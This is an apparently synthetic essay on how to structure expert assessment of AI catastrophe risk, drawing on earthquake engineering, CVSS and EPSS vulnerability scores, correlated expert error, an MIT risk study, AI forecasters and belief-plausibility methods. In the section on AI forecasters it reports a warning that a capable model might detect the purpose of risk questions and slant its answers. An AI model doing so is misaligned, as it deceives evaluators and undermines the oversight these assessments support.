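In the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, the soft ground under much of the city shook slowly and for a long time, which was especially hard on mid-rise buildings. Peak acceleration alone would not have shown the danger, so engineers often describe shaking by its effect on a structure that sways at the same rate as the building.

### Whether AI has an equivalent of shaking

Benchmark scores are easy to measure but leave out things a security expert needs to know, such as how well the system works for an unskilled criminal and how often it refuses. In SaferAI's pilot, two groups of experts assumed the same score and still disagreed widely.

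The success rate in a controlled trial is a better candidate. AI specialists could forecast what share of beginners will complete a laboratory task with AI, a laboratory could measure it, and biosecurity experts could take it as given when they estimate the chance of an epidemic. But the rate would leave out other relevant information, such as how many more people would attempt an attack, which mattered a good deal in Righetti's bioterrorism model.

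The engineers' half of the calculation is also harder to copy for AI because people react to AI. Where an earthquake strikes doesn't depend on which buildings are weak, but criminals choose their targets and methods according to what their tools can do. Clinicians may check a medical tool's work less carefully once it makes fewer mistakes. A change in capability can therefore itself change the chance of harm at each level of capability.

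For these reasons, separate panels look most promising for accidents involving a system whose errors can be counted, such as a tool that summarises patient records, and least promising for deliberate attacks. An assessor who still uses separate panels for attacks could at least give both panels several measurements instead of one, such as the success rate of beginners and the time and money an attack takes.

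### Two scores for every software flaw

Software security divides the work less strictly. Researchers published about 40,000 flaws in the US government's vulnerability database between mid-March and the end of 2025, far more than any company can fix at once. Two public scores help security teams decide which flaws to fix first.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a security flaw from 0 to 10. Assessors record features of the flaw, such as whether an attacker needs a password and how much damage a successful attack does to the system, and a formula turns these into a score. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide*, the base score covers qualities of the flaw that stay the same over time and across users. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that estimates the chance that someone will exploit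 a flaw in the next 30 days. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) notes that defenders often use the two together.

EPSS is usually much better at predicting which flaws attackers will use. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, tested both scores on attacks in December 2022. They supposed that a security team fixed the top 15% or so of flaws on each score:

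| Flaws chosen by | Share of exploited flaws that the team would have fixed | Share of fixed flaws that attackers exploited |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS | 90.4% | 24.1% |

Choosing at random would have covered about 15% of the exploited flaws, so CVSS did roughly twice as well as chance. EPSS's probabilities were also accurate, with a Brier score of 0.016, where lower is better. A low score was easy to get because attackers used only about 4% of all published flaws that month, and forecasting 4% for every flaw would have scored about 0.04, but EPSS's error was less than half of that.

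Jacobs and colleagues, who developed EPSS, trained and tested it on data from the same sensor networks. The sensors recorded any attempt to use a flaw, even against a system that didn't have it. Most of the flaws in the test had been public for a long time, so the model had plenty of past attacks to learn from.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ran a harder test using only new flaws. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as of 30 days after publication, picked the top 5% on each score, and counted how many of those flaws were added to a US government list of exploited flaws in the following 180 days.

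| Flaws published | Later joined the list | CVSS found | EPSS found | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-March to December 2025 | 40 | 5 | 16 | 2 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |

The second row doesn't show that CVSS had caught up, because so many flaws tied at 9.8 that the tie-breaking rule decided most of the top places in the CVSS ranking. Martinuz and Ceravolo put the earliest published flaws first, but with other rules CVSS would have found from one to five of the 11. For the 2025 flaws, CVSS could not have found more than nine under any tie-breaking rule, so EPSS's lead there doesn't depend on how ties were broken. Both scores missed more than half of the flaws that later joined the list. The test is also a little unfair to EPSS, which predicts attacks within 30 days rather than additions to a list within 180.

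The finding most critical of EPSS comes from Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. Fewer than 20% of the exploited flaws they examined had an EPSS score above 50% at any time before joining the government's list, whereas CVSS tended to rate such flaws as severe. They conclude that EPSS rarely predicts exploitation. But if a forecaster correctly gives each of 1,000 flaws a 5% chance of being exploited, attackers will exploit about 50 of them, and none will have scored above 50%. Low scores can also be useful for ranking. Martinuz and Ceravolo mention a flaw that EPSS gave only a 3.5% chance a week after publication, which was enough to put it in the top 5%. It joined the list three months later because attackers had exploited it.

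EPSS has improved since these tests, according to its developer's own figures. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives the version released in June 2026 a score of 0.633 for ranking flaws, up from 0.514 for the version Martinuz and Ceravolo tested. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.025.

CVSS's weak results are a reason not to decide what to fix first by severity alone. They don't make it a bad measure of severity, since it was never meant to predict attacks. An assessor who ranks AI hazards only by how many people they could kill likewise leaves out most of the information about which ones will happen.

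The two scores can be used side by side because every flaw has an official identifier, which makes it clear that both refer to the same flaw. But they don't combine the way the earthquake estimates do. Multiplying a CVSS score of 9.8 by a probability gives a meaningless number, because the 9.8 doesn't measure money lost or count victims. The scores also overlap, because EPSS uses CVSS's ratings among its inputs. Koscinski and colleagues point out that EPSS doesn't account for a particular organisation's defences or the damage an attack would do. Somebody who knows the organisation has to supply that information.

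EPSS can learn from thousands of attacks a month, but a panel estimating the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic has no comparable data, and copying EPSS's division of labour wouldn't provide any.

### The case for people who know both fields

If no measurement can convey all the necessary information between two panels, one person who knows both fields may do better. The 22 participants in a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues came from AI safety, computer security, risk modelling and AI governance. They considered people who know both fields necessary but scarce.

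Some thought good generalist forecasters could partly fill the gap, while others doubted they could on such technical questions. The paper reports these opinions without testing them and doesn't give the number of people who held each view. Several of its writers work at SaferAI, whose method already relies on people who know both AI and security. They have more experience of this problem than almost anyone, but they also have a reason to favour their own design.

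The participants' view makes sense. Someone who understands both a language model and a criminal group can notice that the model's advice fails at the point where the criminals need it, whereas two specialists might each assume that the other has dealt with the problem. But no study has compared the scores of people with both kinds of knowledge and people with only one, so the advantage of having both is still a guess.

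The practical objection to requiring assessors who know both fields is that there are few of them. Most of the security experts SaferAI approached for its ransomware study didn't take part. Under such a requirement, every company and regulator could end up asking the same few dozen people, some of whom would be reviewing their own earlier work. Jackson and colleagues expect practical knowledge of AI to spread to more fields. That seems likely, since a virologist who uses AI every day will learn where it fails without becoming an AI researcher.

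People often learn about both AI and biological weapons because the combination already worries them. This shared bias concerns me more as a limit on what a panel of such experts can add than as a flaw in any one of them.

Assessors who know both fields tend to work for a few organisations and read the same reports, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* equally good experts make errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent experts:

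Effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five experts are as informative as 1.7 independent ones, ten are as informative as 1.8, and no number of them is more informative than 2. If five of the ten come from another profession, and errors are correlated within each profession but not between the two, the ten are as informative as 3.3 independent experts. Adding people who think differently can help much more than adding more people with the ideal background.

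This is the best argument for a joint panel, but it depends on the newcomers being about as accurate as the others. A virologist who badly misunderstands language models could add more error than she removes. Discussion can correct such misunderstandings, though it can also lead everyone to the same wrong answer. A sensible compromise would be to have AI specialists explain what the system can do and answer questions, then have everyone write down an estimate before hearing anyone else's.

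### One panel and 24 risks

The largest recent study with a single panel is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which MIT researchers led in late 2025. Its experts came from 37 countries and gave ratings in three rounds, seeing one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains how the researchers turned those points into two measures. For example, if the expert gave the levels 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points, numbering the levels from 1 to 5 gives an average severity of 2.55, and adding the points for the top three gives a 50% likelihood of at least substantial harm.

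The study therefore gives a likelihood and a severity for every risk, but the experts made only one judgment about each. Moving points to a higher level raises the average severity and often the likelihood too, so risks that rate high on one measure would tend to rate high on the other. The experts also didn't estimate AI's capabilities separately. An expert who gives catastrophe 20 points may expect very capable AI or very poor defences, and the answer doesn't show which. If AI improves faster than expected, nobody can tell how far to correct the estimate.

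Average severity can also hide large differences in expected deaths. The scale describes substantial physical harm as 1 to 99 casualties and catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths. A risk certain to cause substantial harm and a risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm both average 3, although the second risk's expected death toll could be more than 5,000 times as high.

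The experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities" and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks if organisations took no new precautions. With practical, cost-effective precautions, both fell to about 12%. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or severe damage to democracy or rights, so these aren't estimates of the chance that a million people die. The order of the risks deserves little weight, because the five most severe had average ratings between 3.44 and 3.49 and different people rated each one.

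The panel's composition may have pushed the numbers up. Its members specialised in AI risk, and some had volunteered through a public form. The researchers acknowledge that such people may be unusually worried, particularly about the risks they know best, and less well calibrated than proven forecasters. But they argue that generalists lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. Both points are reasonable, and the researchers could have tested them by having some people rate risks outside their own field.

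The study is good evidence of what people who work on AI risk believed in late 2025, including how much they expected precautions to help. It can't show that one panel works better than two, because it used only one design. It also isn't independent of the workshop, since the two papers share four authors.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems might make up for the shortage of people who know both fields. Language models are trained on text about both virology and machine learning, and they can answer hundreds of conditional questions, a task that would tire a human assessor.

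AI systems have also become very good forecasters. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

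These results would make it hard to justify paying a generalist panel for short-term forecasts without also asking an AI system. But the questions had answers within months, so the results have the same limitation as a superforecaster's record.

Shared bias could also be worse among AI systems than among people. SaferAI and others have simulated panels of experts with a single language model, and changing the experts' professions barely changed the answers. Jackson and colleagues cite research in which language models' estimates varied between models and favoured well-documented situations, whereas novel attacks have little documentation. They also warn that a more capable model might detect the purpose of the questions and slant its answers. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more, even if it is less accurate.

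An AI forecaster is therefore more useful as an extra member of a panel than as a replacement for it. If its estimate differs greatly from the practitioners', they can read its reasoning and look for a mistake in its reasoning or their own.

### When a probability hides ignorance

All of these designs usually end with experts stating probabilities. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that this is often the wrong thing to ask for, because a probability doesn't separate randomness from ignorance, and most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophes is ignorance. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also worked on the workshop paper.

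Lohn's example is a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, and it could be as high as four in six if all the hidden sides have stars. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief, the strength of the evidence for something, and the higher figure Plausibility, what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance. Someone who assumes the hidden sides are similar to the visible ones would give a single estimate of one in three.

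For AI, experts would divide their certainty into three parts that add up to 1: evidence that a catastrophe will happen, evidence that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the evidence for by the total evidence on both sides. This allows two people with very different probabilities to agree about the case for catastrophe:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
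|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Worried person | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

These two should argue about the sceptic's reasons for reassurance, because that is where they differ. The same approach could help organise panels. A virologist who knows little about AI could say so instead of guessing, and the organiser would see what expertise the panel lacked.

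The arithmetic has serious problems. Lohn's formula gives a 100% probability of catastrophe whenever an expert has slight evidence for it and none against it, however ignorant the expert is. Combining experts' judgments is also difficult. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the combined Belief is 32%. If they represent evidence against catastrophe, the combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used. Experts who have read the same papers aren't independent, so combining their judgments requires yet another rule.

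Lohn admits that the methods can give strange results and that analysts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. The methods are meant mainly to communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately. But a government deciding how much to spend on vaccines still needs an estimate of the expected harm, and a Belief near zero with a Plausibility near 1 gives it almost no guidance.

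Lohn advises policymakers, after asking for a probability, to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This advice doesn't depend on the arithmetic. The questions take little effort and would suit any of the three designs.

### Who decides how bad is too bad

Experts can estimate how many people an attack would kill, but their expertise doesn't qualify them to decide how many deaths are acceptable. The US National Research Council made this distinction influential in 1983 with *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a report mainly about chemicals that cause cancer. It recommended that agencies distinguish between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it, so that a wish to ban or permit a chemical wouldn't affect the estimate of its risk.

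The report advised against creating two separate organisations because assessors need to know what decisions their work will inform, though people sometimes remember it as recommending the split. It also noted that assessors make choices that science can't settle, such as how to estimate the danger of a small dose to people from the effects of a large dose on rats. It recommended that agencies write down their rules for such choices in advance.

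Critics doubt that facts and values can be separated even that far. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept a claim, and that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. Heather Douglas developed the argument in 2000 using studies of dioxin, in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed cancer. Classifying doubtful cases as cancer makes illness less likely but needless regulation more likely. An AI evaluator has a similar choice when a model gives a vague answer to a dangerous question.

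Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others weigh the consequences. This is a strong reason to ask AI risk assessors for probabilities instead of a verdict such as "safe". Reporting probabilities doesn't remove value judgments entirely, because someone still has to decide which outcomes to count and when the evidence is good enough to state a number.

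The MIT study's severity scale shows how easily a value judgment can get into a technical instrument. Its catastrophic level began at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Taken literally, that equates one death with $100,000, while US government agencies typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million. The researchers had good reasons for their thresholds and warned that the different kinds of harm might not be equivalent. But every expert who used the scale had to use that ratio, whether or not they agreed with it.

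The National Research Council returned to the subject in 1996 with *Understanding Risk*, which recommended that the people affected by a decision take part from the start, including in choosing which harms to study. This is harder for biological weapons because assessors keep the details secret. But members of the public don't need to know how to make a virus to say how they would weigh a small chance of a million deaths against the benefits of releasing a model.
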